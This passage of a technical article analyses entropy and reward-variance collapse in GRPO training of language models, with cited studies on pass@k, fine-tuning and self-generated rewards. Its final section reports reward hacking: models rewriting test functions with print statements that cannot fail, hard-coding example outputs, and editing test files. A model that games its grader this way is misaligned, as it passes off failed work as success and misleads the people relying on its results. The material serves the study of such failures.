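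In the two-token example where A is correct, the average step is one-fifth of the full step when only A is rewarded and four-fifths when only B is penalised, and both steps lower entropy. The covariance formula describes only this average step, so it can't explain why the two kinds of training had opposite effects.

Sampling noise is a plausible reason for the difference. A group contains only a few of the many possible correct answers. If training rewards answers without penalizing any, the correct answers that were sampled gain probability at the expense of correct ones that weren't. Over many batches, this can concentrate the policy on a few answers even if others are just as good. Clipping may also contribute, since it affects rewards and penalties differently. The experiments show that positive advantages matter, but neither study isolates these effects, so the reason is not fully established.

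Making more updates from each batch moves the policy further, which amplifies any existing trend in entropy. With a higher upper clipping limit, entropy rose during training, and extra updates made it rise faster. The comparison doesn't show whether reusing older rollouts has a separate effect, because the runs with more updates per batch also made more updates in total. Entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.118 even with one update per batch, so collapse doesn't depend on reusing rollouts.

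Entropy also depends on the number and variety of training problems. In the same study, models trained on smaller sets ended with lower entropy. At a given size, sets of similar problems lowered it more than random selections did, except at 5,031 problems. Yet a model trained on 616 similar problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set.

### What sampling temperature changes

Sampling temperature changes how the policy's probabilities turn into rollouts. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

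$$\pi_a^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_a/T)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b/T)}$$

Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities in the example from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.667 and 0.333, and raises the entropy of the sampled choice from 0.500 to 0.637. The rollouts immediately become more varied, and the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures rises from 83% to 96%. But the model's weights haven't changed, and its entropy at a temperature of 1 is still 0.500.

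A higher temperature also doesn't change which answers the grader rewards, so if A is correct and B is wrong, training still widens the gap between their logits. A fixed temperature only divides that gap by a constant. Once the gap reaches 10, the less likely token has a probability of 0.005% at a temperature of 1 and 0.7% at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature can therefore delay the loss of variety in the rollouts, but it can't stop entropy from falling if training keeps widening the gap.

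This reasoning follows from the softmax formula and doesn't establish how large the delay will be in a real run. More varied rollouts may include rare correct answers, and rewarding those can temporarily raise entropy. When comparing entropy curves from runs with different temperatures, an engineer should check whether the software computed entropy before or after dividing the logits by the temperature, since this alone can shift the curve.

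### Does a model have to lose entropy to gain accuracy?

Cui and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning trades entropy for accuracy at a predictable rate. They trained 11 base models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. The tasks were maths and coding problems, and the runs used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. One equation fitted the results:

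$$R = -a\exp(H) + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. When entropy reaches zero, $\exp(H)$ is 1 and accuracy is $b - a$, which on this account is the highest accuracy the run can reach. The equation also implies that little improvement remains once entropy is low. A model whose entropy falls from 0.5 nats to 0.1 has already made 84% of the gain it would make by reaching zero.

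The equation fitted more than 200 measurements with just two constants, which stayed the same when Cui and colleagues replaced GRPO with either of two related algorithms. When they fitted the equation to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, it predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points for maths and 1.2 for code.

A close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a simple curve can relate them even if each depends on something else, such as how far training has progressed. Averaged over the 11 models, the first twelfth of training brought 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A prediction made after 36 steps probably covered only a small part of the total change.

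We can expect a limit at zero entropy because a policy with no entropy gives the same answer every time, so with a consistent grader every group is a zero-advantage group. This doesn't mean that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models or with data from outside the current policy.

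Two later experiments show that accuracy can improve without a large loss of entropy:

- **Holding entropy near its starting level.** One run in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its initial value. Entropy ended at 0.31 instead of 0.018, and average maths accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for standard GRPO with four updates per batch. The difference in accuracy is too small to show a benefit, but the model clearly didn't have to use up its entropy to improve.
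- **Training without policy gradients.** Ba and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a model's weights, scores the altered models and moves the weights toward the changes that worked best. Accuracy rose while entropy stayed largely stable. GRPO achieved larger average gains in single-answer accuracy, so it's still possible that some of its advantage depends on concentrating probability.

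Both experiments undermine the claim that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. They don't directly contradict the fitted equation, because Cui and colleagues limited it to reinforcement learning runs that do nothing to control entropy. The equation implies that accuracy should rise whenever entropy falls, which would give a rank correlation close to −1 between entropy and accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy* found correlations that varied widely between tasks, from −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, to 0.09 on MATH-500 and 0.42 on AIME 2024.

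High entropy doesn't guarantee progress either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes a run in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. Cui and colleagues held entropy at different levels and found no relationship between the level and accuracy. They leave open whether a best level exists.

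## Do the two collapses always come together, and is either one a failure?

Policy entropy and reward variance often fall together, but either can fall while the other stays high. Neither drop is a failure in itself, since a model that has learned its training problems may show both. The drops are a concern if the model can no longer produce correct answers that it once could. Researchers usually test for this loss with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

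### The four combinations

Each example in this table concerns eight answers to one prompt.

| | Mixed rewards | Identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **High entropy** | The policy tries several methods on a hard problem, and some of them work | The policy proves a theorem in eight different wordings, all correct |
| **Low entropy** | The policy writes nearly the same solution each time but wavers on one decisive step | The policy writes nearly the same answer each time, always right or always wrong |

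One problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to combining low entropy with mixed rewards. The solution is a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2048. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B usually got every step right until the cube root, then gave answers such as 4, 10.95, 12.7, 12.8 and 13. The answer key lists 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate, and 6.3% of 128 sampled answers matched the key. If the grader accepts only 12.8, about 40% of groups of eight answers have mixed rewards, and almost all of the difference in reward comes from the last line.

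High entropy with identical rewards also occurs in real runs. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Llama and Qwen models with GRPO on small sets of problems. The Llama models reached perfect training reward sooner, at which point all answers in a group get the same reward. But their answers stayed more varied than Qwen's, and the Llama models did worse on new problems.

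*Selective Rollout* (2026) gives examples of low variety with identical rewards from 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. With eight attempts per task, all eight failed in 25 groups and all eight succeeded in 14. In such groups, all the attempts often began with the same actions. With 16 attempts per task, at least one attempt more often began differently, but the number of groups with identical rewards only fell from 39 to 38.

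### How low must entropy be to force identical rewards?

With a consistent grader, zero entropy guarantees identical rewards, but entropy slightly above zero guarantees much less. The grader computes the reward from the text, so the reward can't be more uncertain than the text is. For a pass rate $p$, this means

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)\ \le\ L\,\bar{H}$$

where $L$ is the average length of a rollout in tokens and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy per token.

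By the unanimity formula, more than half of all groups of eight are unanimous when $p$ is below 0.083 or above 0.917. The inequality guarantees such a pass rate only if the whole rollout has less than about 0.29 nats of entropy, or 0.0006 nats per token for a 500-token answer. In the experiments on repeated updates, standard GRPO with four updates per batch ended at 0.018 nats per token, which would be 9 nats over 500 tokens. Entropy can therefore look collapsed on a dashboard while rewards within groups are still mixed. Low entropy doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy either, since at least one training method has kept its accuracy with entropy near zero.

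### Too much fine-tuning before GRPO

Low entropy may still lead to identical rewards indirectly. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) looked for this effect in models trained for different lengths of time with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions. Developers often run SFT first and then start reinforcement learning from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1.

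Aphale and Liu fine-tuned two coding models on 5,000 programming problems and saved checkpoints after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the data. They then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint in the table, with groups of eight and three random seeds. During this training, they tested the models on 40 Python problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark.

| Model | SFT epochs | Entropy before GRPO | pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO |
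|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
| | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 |
| | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

The Qwen checkpoint that looked best before GRPO did worst during it. The DeepSeek checkpoints all ended up close together. Aphale and Liu explain the Qwen result as a chain of causes:

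1. Long fine-tuning concentrates the policy on a few continuations.
2. The eight rollouts for a prompt come out nearly identical.
3. The pass rate falls during GRPO. In one seed, the pass@1 of the 5.8-epoch model fell from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200.
4. At a pass rate of 0.020, 85% of groups are unanimous, nearly all of them failures, and the expected reward variance is only 0.017.
5. With so little signal, the policy stagnates.

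For groups of eight, the threshold $p^*$ is a pass rate of 0.083, below which every attempt fails in more than half of the groups. For groups of 16, the threshold is 0.042. Every DeepSeek checkpoint started at more than four times $p^*$, which fits DeepSeek's steadier results. But DeepSeek's model was also larger and better at the task from the start.

A low pass rate leads to unanimous failure by simple arithmetic, although Aphale and Liu calculated the 85% from test accuracy rather than counting it in the training batches. The step from similar rollouts to a falling pass rate is less well supported. Similar rollouts make a prompt's results all pass or all fail, but that alone doesn't lower the average. The 5.8-epoch model started GRPO at a pass rate of 0.187, where the formula predicts only 19% unanimous groups, so something else probably pushed its pass rate below $p^*$. The learning signal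 hadn't vanished at the low point, because pass@10 recovered from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400.

Aphale and Liu's attempt to fix the collapse with label smoothing raises more doubt about entropy as the cause. Label smoothing trains the model to leave some probability on every token. With it, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint had a pass@1 of 0.600 before GRPO, the best in the study, but its pass@10 during GRPO peaked at 0.214, the worst in the study. A policy's pass@10 can't be lower than its pass@1 on the same test, so if the two evaluations are comparable, the model lost most of its ability before the first check at step 50. It had started far above $p^*$ and with more entropy, so the proposed chain doesn't explain this failure. Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary for GRPO but not sufficient.

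The study's entropy probe uses only the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it doesn't measure the average over a whole rollout that other studies report. The gap between the shallowest and deepest Qwen checkpoints was also much smaller in a separate evaluation after GRPO, with 128 samples per problem. Pass@10 was 0.597 for the 1.0-epoch model and 0.553 for the 5.8-epoch model, both lower than before GRPO. The study is good evidence against choosing a checkpoint by pass@1 alone, but weaker evidence that low entropy caused the trouble.

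Shen and colleagues tested the link by raising entropy. For 20% of training prompts in their main experiments, they had the policy finish a solution that a smaller model had started. When Qwen2.5-7B continued from openings by Gemma-2-2B, its entropy stayed higher than under plain GRPO, especially early in training, and fewer groups were all correct or all wrong. The average reward was also lower. Some of the openings were misleading, so part of the extra reward variance probably came from making easy prompts harder.

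### What pass@k can show

For a prompt with pass rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and use the unbiased estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They then average over prompts. Suppose a test has two problems and the model solves each of them 30% of the time:

| | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | pass@1 | pass@16 |
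|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 99.7% |
| After ordinary convergence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 100% |
| After mode collapse | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Pass@1 rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Pass@16 falls only when the model has lost the ability to solve B. But pass@k detects lost diversity only when the lost answers were needed to solve a problem. A policy that solves every problem by one method scores 100% at every $k$, even if it has lost the ability to use ten other methods.

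*F-GRPO* (2026) therefore also used a more direct measure, how much GRPO reduced the probability of a fixed set of correct solutions that were already rare in the base model. The probability fell most with groups of eight, less with 32 and least with two, roughly matching the pattern of losses in pass@256.

The dispute over pass@k began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families and sizes. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts, up to 256 on some tests. Yue's team concluded that training made the models better at choosing among reasoning paths they already had, but less likely to produce some of them.

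Many later results show the same pattern. Ba and colleagues trained three models on grade-school maths problems and tested each on six tasks. After GRPO training, the models scored below their base versions on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of the 18 model-task pairs. Training with evolution strategies, which left entropy largely stable, raised average pass@16 and pass@32 for all three models.

| Model | Average pass@1: base | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Average pass@32: base | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
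|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

GRPO's average losses at pass@32 were at most 1.6 points. When Ba's team trained a different model on harder maths, GRPO raised average pass@32 from 77.4% to 78.0%, so the loss isn't inevitable. The comparison fits the idea that falling entropy reduces diversity, but the two methods differ in too many ways for it to isolate entropy as the cause.

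*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) applied a stricter test to nine published models, counting a crossover only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some smaller $k$ and significantly behind at some larger one. At limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one model passed, by a narrow margin, and none passed after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The token limit can distort the result. With an 8,000-token limit, one base model left 30.6% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and the grader marked unfinished answers wrong. On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed real crossovers, between about 10 and 60 attempts. The results did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models.

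Yang also ran controlled GRPO experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. All four versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A model Yang trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. Tests with too few attempts can therefore miss a real loss, and badly designed tests can show a loss that isn't there.

The loss comes mostly from a small minority of problems. In Yang's data, the trained model never solved 2–3% of the problems that the base model sometimes solved, but it improved on others of similar difficulty. For example, one base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

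On the lost problems, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. Most of these problems stayed unsolved even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning. When a training prompt is in this state, GRPO gets no reward signal from it to correct the answer.

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs. The share of training prompts with at least seven correct answers out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but more problems went from solved to unsolved.

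When Chen's team trained only on prompts where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Their method penalised every wrong answer, whereas plain GRPO would have given all eight an advantage of zero. This result complicates the view in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that a higher pass@1 with a flat or lower pass@k means training has mainly redistributed probability among existing solutions. A model can gain the ability to solve some problems while losing it for others, so it helps to check individual problems as well as the average.

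*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) connects the question to reward variance. In its small artificial world, whether GRPO taught a new behaviour depended on how many groups were likely to contain a success that used it. Near the threshold between learning the behaviour and not learning it, the outcome depended on luck, so a single run could be misleading in either direction.

### Can a model keep improving after its rewards saturate?

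A model can keep improving after its rewards become nearly identical. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of one easy problem about wind and sampled eight answers per copy. Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100, yet average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a different single problem, average benchmark accuracy rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on 1,209 problems.

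The likely explanation is that accuracy came close to 100% but didn't stay there. Wang's team had added an entropy bonus, which kept the answers varied enough to cause occasional mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy, about one of the 128 groups in a batch contains a mistake, and at 99.5% about five do. The policy-gradient signal did stay above zero after step 100. These runs therefore show that a little reward variance can remain when the reward curve looks flat and can be enough for learning, not that learning can happen without any.

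Wang's team also removed parts of the objective one at a time, with these best scores on MATH-500:

| What the objective contained | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient only | 71.8% |
| Policy gradient and entropy bonus | 75.6% |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty only | 39.0% |

The policy gradient produced most of the gain, but without the entropy bonus the model improved little after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points to the six-benchmark average, and a higher sampling temperature added another 0.8. Much of the total gain had little to do with mathematics, though, since a reward for putting any answer in the expected format, right or wrong, was enough to reach 65.4% on MATH-500.

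Late in the wind-problem run, entropy rose while training accuracy stayed high. By step 1,860, the model's answers to the training problem mixed a correct calculation with multilingual gibberish. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH-500.

Later work only partly confirms these results. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) trained models on single logic puzzles and found that they improved on puzzles of the same type but not on other types. Rahman's team trained models on eight problems and measured the gains separately before and after training reward reached 99% of its maximum. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points before that point and at most 1.5 afterward. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gains were 32.1 and 0.9 points.

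A few later gains were larger, up to 7.1 points for a Llama model on a graph task. Because Rahman and colleagues compare the best later checkpoint with the one at saturation, random variation alone can produce a small apparent gain. Their GRPO objective has no entropy bonus, which may be why they saw less late improvement than Wang's team, but the two studies also differ in their training problems and other settings. The results from Rahman's team support the claim that a few problems can teach a model a great deal, but suggest that most of the learning happens before the rewards saturate.

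## What happens to entropy and reward variance when the policy finds a grader exploit?

When a policy finds a way to exploit the grader on a prompt it usually fails, the reward variance for that prompt rises and then falls to zero. Entropy can rise or fall, depending on how varied the exploiting answers are. The variance curve follows from GRPO's arithmetic, but researchers have rarely plotted either quantity for a real exploit.

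### Why an exploit takes off suddenly

If one answer in a group of eight passes by exploiting the grader and the other seven fail, it gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. In a group of $G$, a lone success gets $\sqrt{G-1}$, the largest advantage that binary rewards allow.

Even so, a rare exploit spreads slowly at first, because few groups contain it. At a rate of 0.1%, it turns up in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight. A simple model combines the two effects. Suppose the policy either exploits the grader, with probability $p$, or fails, and let $z$ be the log-odds of exploiting. Bay and Yearick's formula then says that one step changes $z$ by $\eta\sigma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. While the exploit is rare, $\sigma$ averages about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, so the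 average change in $p$ is

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,\sqrt{G-1}\;p^2$$

With exponential growth, the right-hand side would contain $p$ instead of $p^2$, and every tenfold increase would take equally long. Here, each tenfold increase takes about a tenth as long as the one before. For groups of eight, the full model gives this timetable for a climb from 0.1% to 50%:

| Exploit rate | Share of the total time | Expected reward variance at the end |
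|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 89% | 0.009 |
| From 1% to 10% | 10% | 0.079 |
| From 10% to 50% | 2% | 0.219 |

After the halfway point, the same timings repeat in reverse order, so the climb to 90% is quick and the last few failures take a long time to disappear. A plot of the variance would therefore show a long flat stretch, a narrow peak and a slowly shrinking tail. Real runs can differ a lot from this timetable because chance determines when the first exploits appear, and updates on one prompt also affect others.

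A policy that discovers a valid method for a problem it used to fail traces the same variance curve.

The model leaves out prompts that the policy can already solve some of the time. Correct answers raise the group's mean reward, which reduces an exploit's advantage. In a group with three correct answers, one exploit and four failures, the exploit's advantage is only 1.00. Reward variance is largest when correct and exploiting answers together make up half the total. If the policy already solves a prompt 30% of the time, variance peaks when the exploit reaches 20%. If all eight answers pass, some correct and some exploiting the grader, the update favours neither kind.

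*Wrong the Same Way* gives a formula for this competition, for a policy that has separate parameters for each prompt. If two accepted answers have probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and the prompt's pass rate is $V$, the logarithm of their ratio changes at a rate proportional to

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

The more common answer increases its lead, but this slows to a halt as the pass rate approaches 1. The policy therefore keeps roughly the mixture of correct and exploiting answers it has when the variance vanishes.

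### What happens to entropy

For entropy, it helps to start with the total over a whole answer. Let $H_e$ be the entropy among exploiting answers and $H_o$ the entropy among all others. The total is then

$$H = h(p) + p\,H_e + (1-p)\,H_o$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the two-way choice between exploiting and not exploiting. This first term never exceeds 0.69 nats, so the other two usually decide the outcome.

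Suppose the failing answers have 30 nats of entropy. If the exploit is a stock phrase with 5 nats, entropy falls almost steadily from 30 to 5 as the phrase takes over. If the exploit is a varied program followed by one fixed line that disables the tests, entropy may hardly change.

Training software logs the average entropy per token, which also depends on answer length. An answer with 30 nats of entropy over 500 tokens averages 0.06 nats per token, while one with 5 nats over 20 tokens averages 0.25. If the policy moved from the first kind of answer to the second, the logged entropy would rise about fourfold even though the answers became much less varied.

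### Which quantities researchers have reported

Published accounts of exploits usually include neither entropy nor reward variance in their main results:

| Case | Policy entropy | Reward variance within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on science problems | No | No, but zero in the published example |
| Five self-generated rewards on maths problems | Yes | No |
| Summaries with a target length | No | Overall reward deviation only |
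| Coding problems, 325 runs | No | No |
| Coding problems with replaceable tests | No | No |
| Number puzzles with editable tests | No | No |
| Multiplication with a shared wrong answer | No | No |
| Medical and science answers graded by rubric | No | No |

For most of these cases, the behaviour of the variance is an inference from rewards and exploit rates.

### Rewards that come from the model itself

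Some training methods don't use a grader that knows the right answer. One of them, majority voting, gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the model's most common answer to the prompt, and 0 to the rest. Rahman and colleagues tried this with several models, taking 16 votes per prompt and computing advantages from the first eight answers. On science problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

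By step 846 the model was answering 0 to unrelated problems. Asked for the mass of sucrose in a solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All the rollouts gave the same answer, so each received a reward of 1. The reward variance was therefore zero, and GRPO had no signal to correct the behavior. The entropy may not have been near zero, though, since the reasoning before the final answer could still vary.

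Majority voting makes this outcome unusually easy to reach. The reward is highest when every answer agrees, so training pushes the reward variance toward zero. A policy that always gives the same answer, such as 0, achieves perfect agreement on every prompt.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) logged entropy in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with rewards based on majority voting and once with rewards based on the true answers. Early on, majority voting matched or beat the true answers on three benchmarks, but then its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Entropy dropped faster under majority voting. The team also tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

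The same team offers a theorem to explain the collapse. Each round of training raises the probability of the current majority answer. If the majority answer never changes, the policy converges on the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it is correct. The theorem's convergence rate assumes that each round fully optimises the objective, but a real gradient step only partly optimises it.

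The experiments mostly fit this account. Training the model on single maths problems with a related confidence reward changed whether its top answer was correct for only 3 of 25 problems. For the other 22, training only made its existing top answer more probable. The theorem explains the answers of 0 less well. The model's reasoning still reached the correct results, so 0 was probably not the initial majority answer to those problems. More likely, the majority answer changed during training, which violates the theorem's main assumption.

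He, Zuo and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's own confidence, and found that they failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short answers |
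| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy per token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow directly from the formulas. Every extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short answers score higher. With a per-token average, the model can instead raise its score by lengthening the answer with predictable text.

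The four confidence rewards all favour some form of low entropy, so entropy collapse in those runs is partly a result of the reward design. Reward variance may not fall to zero, however, because confidence scores are continuous and rarely tie exactly. The policy can therefore keep moving toward short or repetitive answers after the differences between rollouts have become trivial.

The two studies disagree about self-certainty. He, Zuo and colleagues found that it was among the slowest rewards to degrade and did not collapse during one pass through the data, while Rahman and colleagues saw it collapse in every setting they tried. He and Zuo's team had tuned the settings for each reward separately, which may account for some of the difference. For majority voting, Rahman's team found one partial exception, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical pretraining and kept its gains on maths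 problems.

### A run that collapsed onto a low reward

A blog post, *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, describes a small run in which the reward deviation fell to zero. The author trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, sampling completions in groups of eight. The reward was minus the distance from the target length, so a 20-character summary earned 0 and a 50-character one earned −30. Less than 1% of the way through the dataset, the model began filling its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. Every completion then had the same length, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped improving.

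The reward and its standard deviation both then went flat. KL divergence had risen as the model moved away from its starting point. With the advantages at zero, the KL penalty was the only active part of the objective, and the divergence fell to about 0.05 and stayed there. The post doesn't report entropy.

This doesn't fit the usual definition of reward hacking, although the post's title calls it that. A completion of 256 characters earns −236, far below what a short summary would get, so the completions in each group tied because they all failed in the same way. The policy may still have had an incentive to write numbers. If each digit takes one token, 256 tokens of digits contain 256 characters, while 256 tokens of English would contain around a thousand and score much worse. The post doesn't test this explanation.

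The KL divergence fell while the reward stayed flat, which is also easy to misread as a recovery. GRPO measures the divergence on text the policy wrote. After a long run of digits, the original model would probably also predict more digits, so the two models can agree closely on useless text.

### Exploits in coding tasks

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest collection of exploit runs. It covers 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, using two Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the model was told that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution but wasn't shown the function. The model could write its own version, and the grader accepted a solution that passed that version. In the other 20 runs, the grader accepted any program that reproduced the example outputs in the prompt, so the model could hard-code them.

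Deng's team defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts count as exploits. Reward variance may peak at a different step. Exploits include failed attempts to fool the grader and correct programs that come with a rigged test function. Honest solutions also earn the full reward, so more than half of the rollouts may already pass when the exploit rate reaches 50%. The team recorded every rollout's reward, so anyone with the data could calculate the variance.

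A higher exploit rate before training didn't reliably bring an earlier onset, whereas in the simple model it always would. Several features of the training set-up mattered too:

- **The order of the problems.** Putting easy problems first brought an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. Four orders that they designed to delay hacking had an onset 96.6% later, on average, than four standard ones. Accuracy before the onset was also slightly higher.
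- **The number of rollouts per prompt.** Onset could come earlier as the number rose from 16 to 64. The team's explanation is that more rollouts make it likelier that the policy will stumble on a rare exploit.

The take-off formula suggests a second reason why the number of rollouts matters. The average push toward a rare exploit is proportional to $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. This difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the average push is nearly the same for both sizes, and larger groups mainly make discovery less dependent on luck. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

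Onset also varies by chance between runs of the same set-up. When the team used five runs to estimate the median onset of five more runs of the same set-up, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, SimHack, had an average error of 11.3%. For each prompt, it tracks only the shares of correct, exploiting and other answers, and it updates them using rewards normalised as in GRPO. The 11.3% slightly understates the error because it includes a set-up with a low learning rate where both methods had zero error, probably because no run reached the threshold. Without that set-up, the simulator's error is 12.9%, which is still impressive for such a simple model.

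Hacking doesn't always rise steadily. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems and let them replace the test function. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model:

1. For about 10 steps, many answers rewrote the tests, but mostly with checks that the model's own program then failed.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models went back to attempting the problems honestly, with little success.
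3. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. This soon dominated training.

Wu and Tang plotted rewards and answer types, but not entropy or within-group reward variance. In the first phase, exploit attempts were common but rewards were low, so most groups probably had eight or more failures and little variance. The variance would have risen only in the third phase, when the rewritten tests began to pass. A plot of reward variance would therefore have looked quite different from a count of exploit attempts.

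The clearest evidence on what drives the return to hacking comes from Wu and Tang, who let at most 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 correct answers out of 256 rollouts contribute to each update. Successful hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini kept solving the problems honestly and never reached the third phase, but Llama-3.2-3B did. This supports the idea that correct answers hold an exploit back by competing with it for probability.

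At the end of the main runs, Phi-4-mini exploited the grader on 99.9% of test attempts and Llama on 78.9%. If training prompts had the same rates, about 98% of Phi's groups of 16 would have been unanimous. Llama's share could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, depending on how much the rate varied between prompts.

In both LeetCode studies, the model had an obvious loophole. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines where the tendency to use loopholes comes from. The model must combine a set of numbers into a target value, using each number once. It receives one file for the solution and another with the test, and can edit both. The reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate check records whether the arithmetic is right.

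When GRPO was applied directly to eight models, only two learned to exploit the test. The other models were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% cheated. During GRPO after this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached exploit rates of 80–90%, two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B still did not exploit the test. In the models with the highest exploit rates, correct solutions became rarer as the exploit spread.

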